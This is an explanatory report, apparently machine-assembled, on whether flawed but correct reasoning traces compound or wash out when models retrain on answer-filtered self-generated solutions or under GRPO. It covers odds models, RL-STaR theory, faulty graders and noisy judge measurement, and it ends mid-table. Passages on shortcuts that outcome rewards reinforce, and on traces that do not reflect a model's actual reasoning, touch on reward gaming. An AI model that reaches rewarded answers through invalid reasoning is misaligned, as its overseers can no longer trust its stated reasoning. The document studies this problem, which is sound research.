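# Do flawed but correct reasoning traces compound or wash out when a model is retrained on them?

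## How answer-filtered self-training keeps flawed reasoning

Large language models usually reason through a mathematics problem in writing before they give a final answer, and this written reasoning is called a trace. Since at least 2022, developers have trained models on their own traces. A model attempts a large set of problems, a program discards the attempts with a wrong final answer, and the model trains on the rest. Nobody has to write solutions by hand, and comparing a number with an answer key takes almost no computation.

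The filter checks only the final answer. A solution that contains a wrong step but reaches the right number enters the training set with the sound ones, and the next version of the model learns from both. Researchers disagree about what happens to these flaws when the cycle repeats. This matters when people rely on the steps as well as the result, as students do when learning how to solve a problem.

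### The loop in STaR and ReST-EM

One cycle of the procedure, or round, runs as follows.

1. The model writes one or more solutions to each problem in a training set with known answers.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and keeps the solution if that answer matches the reference. This rule is the answer filter.
3. The developers fine-tune a model on the kept solutions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to imitate a given text token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The training loss adds up the negative log-probability of every token in the solution, so a wrong intermediate line is as much a target as the final answer.
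4. The fine-tuned model writes the solutions for the next round.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) presented what they believed was the first technique that let a pretrained language model repeatedly improve itself in this way. They started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a prompt with about ten worked examples. GPT-J wrote one solution per problem, choosing the most likely token at each step. After filtering, the team fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the remaining solutions, used the fine-tuned model to write new ones, and repeated this until performance stopped rising. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, accuracy rose from 3.1 percent with prompting alone to 10.1 percent after 36 iterations.

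Problems the model never solved added no training data to this loop, so the team added a step they named rationalization. They put the right answer into the prompt as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint and trained the model on the reasoning as if it had found the solution unaided.

Zelikman and colleagues say the method assumes that traces leading to right answers are of better quality than traces leading to wrong ones. This can be true even if many of the traces leading to right answers are bad.

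In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran the loop on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models, under the name ReST-EM. They sampled 32 solutions for each problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and kept at most 10 correct ones per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training set. They left out rationalization because, in their preliminary experiments, it substantially increased the number of solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning. A model that has the answer in its prompt can end on that answer even if its steps are wrong.

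Both methods start each round's fine-tuning from the original model. A bad habit from round two can therefore reach round three only through the solutions that the round-two model wrote and the filter kept. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) instead started each round from the previous round's model, so habits could also carry over in the weights.

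### Reinforcement learning with the same check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a reward instead of a filter. The model samples solutions, an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring solutions more likely. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes RLVR as the standard way to train long reasoning and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) as the dominant algorithm for it. In mathematics, the score normally depends only on the final answer, so flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer can still be rewarded. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a correct solution may also lose its reward because the model formatted the answer differently.

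GRPO scores each solution against the others for the same problem:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right solution a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the two right solutions more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If one of the two right solutions contains a false step, it still gets the same score as the sound one. When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

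STaR and ReST-EM drop failed solutions before fine-tuning, so those solutions have no effect on the model, whereas GRPO's negative scores make the model less likely to produce them. Zelikman and colleagues show that STaR approximates a reinforcement-learning update in which failures contribute zero. ReST-EM also collects a whole round of solutions from one frozen model before it trains, while RLVR updates the model continually and samples from the latest version. An RLVR run therefore has no rounds in the strict sense, so researchers compare checkpoints saved during training.

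### Two errors that cancel

A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and then sells 15 rolls. How many remain? The right calculation is 6 × 8 = 48 and 48 − 15 = 33. Suppose the model writes:

6 × 8 = 46
46 − 15 = 33

The product should be 48, so 46 is 2 too low. The subtraction should then give 31, but the solution writes 33, which is 2 too high, so the errors cancel. Because the final answer is correct, the answer filter keeps the solution. SFT then raises the probability of writing "6 × 8 = 46" in this context, and GRPO would do the same in any group with at least one failure.

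Real cases are often messier. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) show a solution by a model they had trained with STaR's procedure. In the problem, a character goes out three times a day, changes his face mask twice each time, and needs masks for two days. The model correctly finds 6 masks a day, then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2 and answers 12. The answer and every multiplication are correct, so a program that only recomputed the arithmetic would pass the trace.

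### What counts as a flaw

People who complain about bad reasoning behind right answers conflate several different things. A flawed-but-correct trace, like the baker's above, ends in the right answer but contains an invalid step that no later step corrects.

Now suppose the model writes 6 × 8 = 46, then corrects the product to 48 and subtracts 15 from that. The false line is still there, but the answer depends on the corrected figure. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a "flawed positive" as a solution with the right answer and at least one logically invalid step, which, read literally, includes the repaired trace. However, the paper discusses self-correction separately, saying that it helps early in training but could count as a flaw when a right answer depends heavily on very long solutions. For this report's question, it seems unwise to group repaired traces with uncorrected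 ones, because training on repaired traces may teach a model to check its work rather than that 6 × 8 is 46.

A trace can also be incomplete without containing anything false. For example, "The baker sold some of the rolls, so 33 remain" does not include the calculation that gives 33. Zelikman and colleagues found such traces among their model's correct answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. In one, the model restated the question's requirement, a place to gain knowledge other than school or text, and then gave the answer "meeting" without explaining why. Whether this counts as an error depends on the grading criteria. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, require a correct trace to be both logically accurate and complete, so this one fails. Uesato and colleagues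 told their human annotators to look for steps that were incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the solution, so a trace that only leaves out steps could pass.

Finally, the model may not have used the trace at all. Every line about the rolls could be right even if the model produced 33 from memory of a similar problem. The fault is then in the link between text and answer, which reading the text will not normally reveal. Uesato and colleagues caution that written traces do not necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning. Occasionally the mismatch is visible. A STaR model that had seen answer hints during training was asked where Billy waited for his wife to arrive from France. It reasoned that people wait for flights at an airport, then chose "train station", the dataset's answer. The model may also have ignored the baker's trace, since 46 minus 15 is 31, not 33,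 but the flawed step does not prove that it did.

### Three possible outcomes over five rounds

The trace-error rate is the share of correct-answer traces that are flawed. If a model produces *S* sound and *F* flawed traces with right answers in *N* attempts, then

accuracy = (*S* + *F*) / *N*
trace-error rate = *F* / (*S* + *F*)

Flaws compound if this rate rises over rounds, persist if it stays level, and wash out if it falls. The comparison has to use the same problems and check in every round, because a model that starts solving harder problems changes the pool of right answers. In the invented figures below, accuracy follows the same curve in all three cases.

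| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all three cases | 50% | 60% | 68% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Trace-error rate, compounding | 30% | 35% | 40% | 44% | 47% | 50% |
| Trace-error rate, persistence | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Trace-error rate, wash-out | 30% | 24% | 19% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

At the start, 100 attempts yield 35 right answers with sound reasoning and 15 with flawed reasoning. If flaws compound, after five rounds the model produces 40 of each, so flawed solutions account for 25 of the 30 additional right answers. If flaws wash out, the same accuracy consists of 72 sound and 8 flawed solutions. If flaws persist at the same rate, the split is 56 and 24, so the model produces more flawed solutions than before even though their share of right answers is still 30 percent. Ding and colleagues report a similar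 pattern in one reinforcement-learning run, with a flawed share near 30 percent while accuracy rose.

Accuracy cannot separate the three cases because it measures only the sum *S* + *F*. In practice, models with similar accuracy can have different trace-error rates. Uesato and colleagues compared a model trained on its own answer-filtered solutions with one trained to imitate human-written solutions. The first got 23.5 percent of final answers wrong and the second 22.3 percent, but their trace-error rates were 19.8 and 11.4 percent. The human ratings behind those trace-error rates were noisy.

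Pass@k, another common measure, also ignores the reasoning. It is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled solutions has the right final answer, so one lucky guess is enough. Random guessing among five options gives a pass@1 of 20 percent and a pass@10 of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Wen and colleagues therefore propose a stricter version that gives credit only when the trace and the final answer are both correct. This requires a judge, a model or program that decides whether the steps are valid, and the reliability of the result depends on the judge's accuracy.

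### Imitation against selection

One reason to expect harm is that SFT teaches a model to reproduce its training set, which includes flawed traces. Zhang argues that when one arithmetic error compensates for another, the model learns the bad arithmetic and the damage builds over rounds. When Uesato and colleagues started from a model that had only been prompted, they did not reuse solutions from early rounds, because those contained many trace errors that they did not want the model to imitate. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling with more randomness produced more right answers with incorrect reasoning, and on arithmetic the written working gradually became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

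Flaws could also be expected to wash out, because bad reasoning usually leads to wrong answers, at least in mathematics, and the filter removes traces with wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues suggest for this reason that training on final answers should do more to induce sound reasoning in mathematics than elsewhere. Wen and colleagues explicitly assume that correct reasoning is more likely than incorrect reasoning to end in the right answer, and derive a formal result about GRPO from that assumption.

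Filtering by answer could make a faulty shortcut rare within a few rounds if it succeeds much less often than a sound method. Suppose a model uses each on half its attempts, and the sound method gives the right answer 90 percent of the time and the shortcut 30 percent. Out of 100 attempts, 45 sound and 15 faulty ones pass the filter, so the shortcut makes up 25 percent of the training set. If the retrained model uses the two methods in that proportion, with the same success rates, the shortcut's share falls to 10 percent in the next training set and to less than 4 percent in the one after that.

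This calculation assumes that the model copies the shortcut but reaches the right answer with it only by chance. If the model instead learns the baker's solution with both errors, the flawed trace always ends in 33, so the filter never removes it and the share of flawed traces stays the same. Much of the disagreement is about which of these two cases retraining more closely resembles.

Neither version makes flaws compound, and the argument from imitation does not explain why they would. A model that has learned that 6 × 8 is 46 will mostly get wrong answers when it applies this to new problems, and the filter will discard them. That would hurt accuracy, but it would not by itself raise the share of flawed traces among the right answers. The share would rise only if flawed traces had some advantage over sound ones, such as being easier to imitate or using a shortcut that reaches the right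 answer more often than the model's attempts at proper reasoning. Such a shortcut is quite possible for a weak model on multiple-choice questions, and Zelikman and colleagues warned that tasks with a high chance of a lucky guess yield many poor traces.

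## What the theory predicts over repeated rounds

### The odds model

Extending the earlier calculation for a faulty shortcut to any pair of success rates shows how large an advantage flawed traces need before they spread. The calculation is original to this report and leaves out most of what happens in real training.

Let *p* be the share of a model's attempts whose reasoning is valid throughout, whether or not the answer is right. A valid attempt reaches the right answer with probability *a*, and a flawed attempt with probability *b*. (Even *a* can be below 1, because a model may break off early or write its answer in a form that the program cannot read.) Of all attempts, the filter keeps a fraction *pa* that is valid and a fraction (1 − *p*)*b* that is flawed. If the retrained model reproduces this mixture exactly, its new share of valid attempts is

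*p*′ = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

and the odds of valid reasoning become

*p*′ / (1 − *p*′) = (*a* / *b*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Every round therefore multiplies the odds by *a*/*b*. The table starts from *p* = 0.60, which means odds of 1.5.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.3: valid share | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| accuracy | 66% | 79% | 86% | 89% |
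| *a* = *b* = 0.9: valid share | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| *a* = 0.9, *b* = 1.0: valid share | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| accuracy | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 94.8% |

Flaws that succeed only by luck soon become rare, as with the earlier shortcut. Harmless flaws, such as a false remark that no later step uses, succeed as often as valid reasoning, so the filter doesn't change their share. A shortcut becomes more common if it reaches the right answer more often than the model's valid reasoning, and accuracy rises with it. In that case, the trace-error rate goes from 43 to 50 percent while accuracy improves by less than one point. The share of valid reasoning would take 25 rounds to fall to 10 percent, so an experiment with three or four rounds could easily miss the trend.

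Real flaws will have different success rates, so the average of *b* can mislead. Suppose 60 percent of attempts are valid and succeed 90 percent of the time, 30 percent are guesses that succeed 20 percent of the time, and 10 percent use a shortcut that always works. The flawed attempts have an average success rate of only 40 percent. Their combined share falls from 40 percent to 23 percent after one round and 19 percent after two, so anyone who stopped there would conclude that flaws wash out. But by then the guesses have almost gone and nearly all the remaining flawed attempts use the shortcut, so the flawed share rises slightly in round three and reaches 32 percent in round ten.

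*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeatedly retraining a model on curated samples makes its outputs converge to the regions of highest reward. When samples are filtered by their final answers, those regions contain every trace that reliably ends in the right answer, including the flawed ones.

Assuming exact copying also ignores how easy a method is to learn. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) considers training data on which a shortcut predicts the reward so well that also knowing whether the model reasoned properly would not improve the prediction. If the shortcut is also much easier to learn than proper reasoning, then by the paper's theorem, outcome training has a solution dominated by the shortcut. The theorem does not show that training will find that solution, but it gives one reason a shortcut might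 spread even when *a* and *b* are equal.

### Why cancelling errors become rare in RL-STaR

The odds model takes *a* and *b* as given, whereas *RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) derives success rates from the individual steps of a solution. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, traces with incorrect steps become rarer in STaR's training data at each iteration and eventually vanish.

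In the theory, a solution is a chain with a fixed number of steps, and each question has one correct chain. The model generates each step from only the step before it (the Markov property). For example, to add 1 + 2 + 3 + 4, the model writes 3 + 3 + 4, then 6 + 4, then 10, and the 10 depends only on "6 + 4".

The smallest example has two questions, two steps and two options at each step. A model that gets the first step wrong moves onto the other question's chain, and can then reach the right answer only by making a second mistake that takes it back. Suppose the model gets each step right 60 percent of the time. It produces a valid chain in 36 percent of attempts and two cancelling errors in 16 percent, so its accuracy is 52 percent and its trace-error rate is 31 percent (16/52).

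The filter favours a correct first step, because 60 percent of the attempts that begin correctly pass and only 40 percent of those that begin wrongly do. After one round, the model gets each step right 69 percent of the time. A second mistake is now less likely, so a wrong first step leads to the right answer only 31 percent of the time. In effect, *a* has risen and *b* has fallen, so the next round selects more strongly for correct first steps. Over three rounds, the trace-error rate drops from 31 percent to 16.5, 3.8 and 0.2 percent.

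The general theorem covers any number of steps and options, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The model sees only the previous step when it writes the next one.
- The starting model beats random choice at every step, or matches it at one step and beats it at all the others. If two or more steps are at chance, the theorem predicts no improvement at all.
- At each step, the starting model is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options.
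- Retraining reproduces the frequencies in the kept data exactly.
- The training set holds one question–answer pair for each correct chain, and the number of options stays the same from step to step.

Chang and colleagues also left out STaR's answer hints.

The Markov property matters most here, and Chang and colleagues show what happens without it. If the model in the small example can see the question as well as the first step, it learns to finish correctly after either first step, because all the kept chains end in the right answer. With the figures above, accuracy on the training questions rises from 52 to 100 percent after one round, while the trace-error rate stays at 31 percent in every later round. The same happens when a model learns the baker's solution with both errors.

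Language models see the question and all the earlier text, but Chang and colleagues argue that the next step usually depends on only a few recent steps, so models approximate the Markov property in practice. That is plausible for a long calculation with many reusable parts. It seems less safe to assume when developers train a model on the same short problems every round, because the model can memorize the answer to each question.

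The team's own experiments cannot settle this, because each model could see only the previous step, a restriction the team imposed to match the theory. They trained GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Phi-3-mini on small symbolic tasks, such as converting decimal numbers to binary, and the share of incorrect chains in the training data fell as predicted. Instead of copying the data exactly, the models gave extra probability to its most frequent steps, which were correct in these tasks, and so improved faster than the theory predicted. The same tendency would presumably strengthen a flawed step if that step were the most frequent.

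### The same condition in GRPO

Wen and colleagues reached a similar result for GRPO. Their main assumption, "logical coherence", is that *a* is greater than *b*. They also assume that each group is large enough for its average and standard deviation to settle at their expected values, and that the rewards within it are not all the same.

The proof needs only a few lines. The average reward in a large group is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. A valid attempt has an expected reward of *a* and a flawed one of *b*, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation σ gives

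expected score of a valid attempt = (1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) / σ
expected score of a flawed attempt = −*p*(*a* − *b*) / σ

If *a* exceeds *b*, valid attempts have a positive expected score and flawed attempts a negative one, so training on average makes valid reasoning more likely. With *p* = 0.60, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3, the expected scores are +0.51 for valid attempts and −0.76 for flawed ones. If *b* is 1.0 instead, the scores become −0.17 and +0.25, so GRPO reinforces the flawed attempts.

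Because GRPO still rewards flawed attempts that reach the right answer, flawed reasoning becomes less common only when other flawed attempts fail, as in the odds model. The theorem therefore concerns the valid share of all attempts, while the trace-error rate also depends on how *b* changes during training. If *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.7 but *b* rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the trace-error rate rises from 18 to 28 percent. Wen and colleagues expect *b* to fall as training weakens spurious correlations, but their proof does not establish this, and *b* rises in the version of RL-STaR without the Markov property.

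The proof also doesn't use anything about what makes reasoning valid. Wen and colleagues substitute "long" and "short" for "correct" and "incorrect" to explain why responses get longer during training. By the same argument, any feature that correlates with right answers would become more common. They also acknowledge that logical coherence may fail. A bias from pretraining can happen to produce right answers, and GRPO may then reinforce the incorrect reasoning behind them. They suggest human feedback or guidance from solutions the model did not write as possible remedies.

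The same quantity, *a* − *b*, appears in research on faulty graders. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied GRPO with a grader that sometimes accepts wrong solutions and rejects right ones. They found that the direction of training depends on *J*, the grader's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. The share of bad solutions shrinks towards zero if *J* is positive, grows until they dominate if *J* is negative, and doesn't change systematically if *J* is zero. In experiments on Python programming with a 3-billion-parameter model, validation accuracy switched from rising to falling as added noise pushed *J* below zero.

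Their paper is about wrong answers, but its theory extends easily to flawed traces. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the designer wants the reward to reflect valid reasoning. Under that definition, an answer key has a true-positive rate of *a* and a false-positive rate of *b*.

This analysis suggests that GRPO would differ from the odds model in two ways, the first of which is speed. When valid attempts sometimes fail, the bad share under GRPO eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is training time, so halving it requires doubling the total training time. In the odds model, it shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. A small remainder of flawed traces could therefore last much longer under GRPO.

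Under GRPO, whether a harmless flaw spreads or dies out may depend on how common it is at the start. Rad and colleagues group solutions into recurring reasoning paths and find that, among equally rewarded paths, the one that starts out most common eventually takes over. Training raises the score of a common path more because the model samples it more often, and this makes it more common still. If a sound path and a harmlessly flawed one both always reach the right answer and start with a 60–40 split, the more common one takes over, even if it is the flawed one. With a different update, which penalizes distance from the current model, equally rewarded paths keep their relative shares.

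Some evidence supports the prediction that bad solutions do not become more common when *J* is positive. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested preregistered predictions about reward checks that were too lenient but still distinguished right from wrong solutions on average. Wrong solutions that passed the checks did not become more common in any of three model families, and in one they declined slightly. However, the paper warns that averages are too coarse for finding problems with individual tasks.

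*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) gives some support to that warning. When a grader wrongly rewarded a particular behaviour, the outcome depended mainly on how often the model already showed the behaviour and how closely the behaviour tracked the true reward. The grader's average error rate at the start did not predict the outcome. Similarly, in the mixture of guesses and a dependable shortcut above, the average success rate does not reveal the one flaw that grows.

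### When outcome rewards teach the wrong steps

In *RL-STaR* the starting model only has to beat chance at nearly every step, because a model that takes a wrong step there can't reliably get back to the right answer. In other problems, a model can reliably recover from a wrong step. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) worked out which intermediate steps a model learns when only its final answer is rewarded. Their model starts with a fixed set of skills and has to learn which one to apply at each position. It trains only on successful attempts, much like filtering traces by their answers.

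For each skill at each position, they compare two probabilities:

task-advantage ratio = P(success if the model uses the skill here) / P(success if it does not)

The average update favours the skill if the ratio is above 1 and suppresses it if the ratio is below 1. For a single decision, the ratio is *a*/*b*. The probabilities also depend on what the current model tends to do afterwards, so a correct step can have a ratio below 1 if the model usually mishandles the steps that follow.

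Barzilai and colleagues show that training finds the correct sequence with high probability if the correct skill has a clear advantage at every position and keeps it as the model improves. Their bound on the number of updates grows with the square of the sequence length, which keeps long solutions learnable. The condition holds when every wrong step independently lowers the chance of success. For example, if a model recovers from each wrong step 30 percent of the time, choosing the correct skill makes success at least 3.3 times as likely as choosing a wrong one, however long the solution is.

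In parity problems, a correct step barely raises the chance of a right answer. The model scans a row of bits, each +1 or −1, and has to work out which hidden subset to multiply together. Any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time, and choosing one bit correctly helps only if all the other choices are right. With 20 bits and a model that starts by choosing at random, the guaranteed advantage of a correct step is about one in 500,000, so training would take impractically long to pick it up. Barzilai and colleagues consider such a weak signal unlikely in ordinary reasoning problems, where a wrong step usually reduces the chance of a right answer.

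They also built a simple case in which training settles on the wrong steps. The question is either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two digits. Writing 1, 1 is always acceptable. Writing 2, 2 is acceptable only when the question is 1, and mixed pairs always fail. Let *q* be the model's initial chance of choosing 1 at each position. If it writes 1 first, it succeeds with probability *q*, because it must write 1 again. If it writes 2 first, it succeeds with probability (1 − *q*)/2, because it must write 2 again and the question must be 1. The correct first digit is therefore more likely to succeed only if *q* is greater than 1/3.

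When training starts at *q* = 0.25, the correct first digit leads to a right answer 25 percent of the time and the wrong one 37.5 percent. Training moves the model towards always writing 2, 2. Accuracy rises from 34 to 50 percent and stays there, although a perfect method was available from the start. Training favours the wrong method because the starting model rarely completes the right one. A weak model could plausibly face the same situation when choosing between a long derivation and a crude estimate.

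### Few samples, missing solutions and shared habits

All these results describe average behaviour, as if the model drew an unlimited number of attempts, but Singh and colleagues kept at most ten solutions per problem. If ten kept solutions come from a mixture that is 60 percent valid, the number of valid ones will typically vary by about 1.5 either side of six. Rad and colleagues compare this variation to genetic drift, in which chance alone makes a gene common or rare in a small population, and add that it shrinks with the square root of the group size.

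Drift matters most when *a* equals *b* and selection has no effect. Suppose the model copied each problem's ten solutions without any influence from other problems. Each problem's share of valid solutions would change randomly from round to round until its solutions were all valid or all flawed. Starting from 60 percent valid, about 60 percent of problems would end up with only valid solutions and 40 percent with only flawed ones. The overall trace-error rate would barely change, even though many problems would have lost their valid solutions.

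Small groups can also slow the growth of a dependable shortcut. In the case with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 1.0, the model starts at 94 percent accuracy, so 61 percent of groups of eight contain no failures and give GRPO no learning signal.

If a problem has no valid attempts, *p* is zero and multiplying the odds keeps it at zero. The filter can still keep flawed solutions that reach the right answer, and those will be the only examples the model sees for that problem. A low *p* can have almost the same effect. If valid solutions make up one in a thousand attempts and flawed solutions with the right answer make up 5 percent, then in 32 attempts there is a 3 percent chance of getting at least one valid solution and an 81 percent chance of getting at least one of the flawed ones. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) describes correct solutions this rare as effectively invisible to training, though it adds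 that training can sometimes raise their probability until sampling finds them.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) examined 22 problems on which a model trained with RLVR had become locked into wrong answers. Thirteen of them produced no right answer in 4,352 attempts each. For nine locked problems, the researchers had a verified correct trace from the original model. When they gave the trained model the first 4,096 tokens of that trace, nearly the whole solution, it reached the right answer in only 17 percent of attempts. On one problem it identified the decisive step, then rejected it and returned to its usual wrong answer. These results show that training can make a valid solution very hard to recover, although an answer filter would keep the failed attempts from adding flawed traces to the training set.

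*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) found a more encouraging pattern among 3,795 problems that a model had failed in all eight of its initial attempts. During training, the cumulative share with at least one right answer rose to about 65 percent. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem, since a model with a 20 percent success rate would fail eight times in a row about one time in six. The method also used no answer key and did not apply the training signal to the final answer, so the result may not carry over to an ordinary filter. The figure counts right answers, which may have come from flawed traces.

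The simple models also treat each problem, or each step, as separate. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) give a formula for how an update on one problem affects another. To a first approximation,

change in log-probability of solution B = learning rate × similarity × score of solution A

Similarity here is the dot product of two solutions' gradients, the directions to move the model's parameters to make each solution more likely. If the baker's solution has a positive score and a positive similarity to a solution about boxes of eggs, training on the first also makes the second more likely. A flawed step could therefore spread to new problems. If it gives wrong answers there, the filter can select against it, which it could not do on the baker's problem alone.

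Whether a habit shared across problem types survives depends on how often it succeeds over the whole training set. Suppose a shortcut always works on one type of problem and works 10 percent of the time on another, while valid reasoning works 90 percent of the time on both. Suppose also that the model uses the shortcut equally often on both types. If the first type makes up 80 percent of the training set, the shortcut succeeds 82 percent of the time overall, less often than valid reasoning, so it becomes less common. If the first type makes up 95 percent, the shortcut succeeds 95.5 percent of the time and becomes more common, even though it fails 90 percent of the time on the second type.

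Nguyen and colleagues found signs of such spreading in models trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems. As training went on, updates on one problem affected others more strongly, and the models tended to apply strategies from problems they already solved easily to the rest. Average accuracy rose, but the models became less likely to produce correct solutions that the original model had written for other problems. After about 300 steps, the trained model solved fewer problems than the original when both had 256 attempts at each problem. In a later experiment, *ReSI-Math* (2026) trained models on one problem at a time and found that relearning one problem could suppress a model's ability to solve others it had already mastered. Both papers judged solutions by their final answers, so they show that habits spread between problems but not whether flawed habits spread more easily than sound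 ones.

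## Counting trace errors across rounds, and what distorts the count

To test these predictions, researchers have to measure the trace-error rate in at least two rounds, and the change may be small. In the odds model's example of a dependable shortcut, the rate rises from 43 to 50 percent over three rounds. Changes in the problems, the judge or the answer format can easily produce a shift of that size even if the reasoning stays the same.

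### A changing mix of problems

Keeping the test problems fixed doesn't fully solve the first difficulty. As a model improves, more of its right answers come from hard problems, where flawed reasoning is probably more common. The figures below are invented.

| | Earlier round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 90 correct traces, 5% flawed | 100 correct traces, 4% flawed |
| Hard problems | 10 correct traces, 40% flawed | 50 correct traces, 36% flawed |
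| All problems | 100 correct traces, 8.5% flawed | 150 correct traces, 14.7% flawed |

The reasoning improved on both easy and hard problems, but the overall rate of flawed traces rose by more than six points because hard problems went from a tenth of the correct answers to a third. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Reweighting the later round to the earlier round's mix of 90 percent easy and 10 percent hard problems gives a rate of 7.2 percent, which correctly shows a fall.

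A more careful method is to calculate the rate for each problem and average over the problems with right answers in both rounds. This leaves out newly solved problems, where flaws may be especially common, so those need a separate figure.

Estimating the rate for a single problem requires many samples. If a model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, 16 attempts will produce no right answer 44 percent of the time. With 64 attempts that falls to 4 percent, but on average only about three traces will reach the right answer. The randomness of the sampling also has to stay the same across rounds, since Zelikman and colleagues found that increasing it led to more traces that reached the right answer through incorrect reasoning.

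### How judge errors flatten a trend

Every judge misses some flawed traces and wrongly flags some sound ones. Call the share of flawed traces it flags the catch rate, and the share of sound traces it flags the false-alarm rate. Then

measured rate = false-alarm rate + (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × true rate

Suppose a judge has a catch rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. If the true trace-error rate halves from 10 to 5 percent, the measured rate falls by only about a fifth, from 17 to 13.5 percent. The catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, here 0.7, is the same *J* that Rad and colleagues used for faulty graders. As long as *J* is positive and the judge's catch and false-alarm rates stay constant, the measured trend is smaller than the true one but goes in the same direction.

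*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general formula and its inverse, the Rogan–Gladen correction, long used in epidemiology:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the later round above, (13.5 − 10) / 0.7 recovers the true 5 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's two error rates from a human-labelled sample, then reporting the corrected figure with a confidence interval.

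The correction does not restore the lost precision. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance of the corrected estimate scales as 1/*J*², so halving *J* roughly quadruples it. An experiment would need about 430 correct traces per round with a perfect judge, and about 1,650 with the judge above, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall from 10 to 5 percent at the 5 percent significance level. Both figures assume independent traces, but repeated samples of one problem tend to resemble each other, so real experiments need more.

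The distortion is worse if the judge's error rates change between rounds. Suppose that while the true rate falls from 10 to 5 percent, the false alarm rate rises from 10 to 15 percent. The measured rate then rises from 17 to about 18 percent, so an improvement looks like a decline. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* distinguishes between calibrating a judge once for all models and calibrating it for each model. Comparing rounds seems to require calibrating the judge for each round's model, or at least checking that the error rates agree, because retraining can change how a model writes.

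A judge can wrongly flag longer traces more often simply because they have more steps. If it checks each step separately and wrongly flags 2 percent of valid ones, it will flag about 18 percent of sound ten-step traces and 55 percent of sound forty-step traces, assuming its mistakes are independent. A model that learned to write longer solutions would therefore appear to reason worse.

### Human readers, programs and model judges

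Human readers can notice a misread question or an unjustified assumption, but they are slow and they disagree, as in the noisy ratings that Uesato and colleagues collected. Random disagreement flattens a trend, like any other judge error. A drifting standard is more dangerous. If annotators read the first round in March and the fifth in June, and become stricter in between, the later model will look worse than it is. Shuffling the traces from all rounds together and hiding which round each came from largely avoids this.

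A program that recomputes each equation applies the same rule every time and should raise few false alarms. But it checks only arithmetic, so it would pass a trace like the face-mask solution. Suppose 10 percent of traces with correct answers contain bad arithmetic and another 10 percent misread the problem. If those shares become 2 and 18 percent after several rounds, the program's error rate drops from 10 to 2 percent, while the true share of flawed traces stays at 20 percent. The program's error rate would also drop if the model wrote fewer equations.

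Model judges, which Wen and colleagues used, can check thousands of traces for more than bad arithmetic. But their accuracy may vary with a trace's length, style and difficulty, all of which training can change. A trend measured by an uncalibrated judge is therefore hard to trust unless the trend is large.

Current judges also miss many errors. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested them on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to recent competition problems in which people had marked the incorrect steps. The catch rates below come from the paper, and the false-alarm rates are calculated from the balanced accuracy it reports. The last column applies these step-level rates to whole traces as an illustration.

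| Judge | Wrong steps caught | Valid steps flagged | A true fall from 10% to 5% would appear as |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | 15% | 21.8% to 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.5% | 10% | 15.3% to 12.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.5% | 10% | 14.4% to 12.0% |
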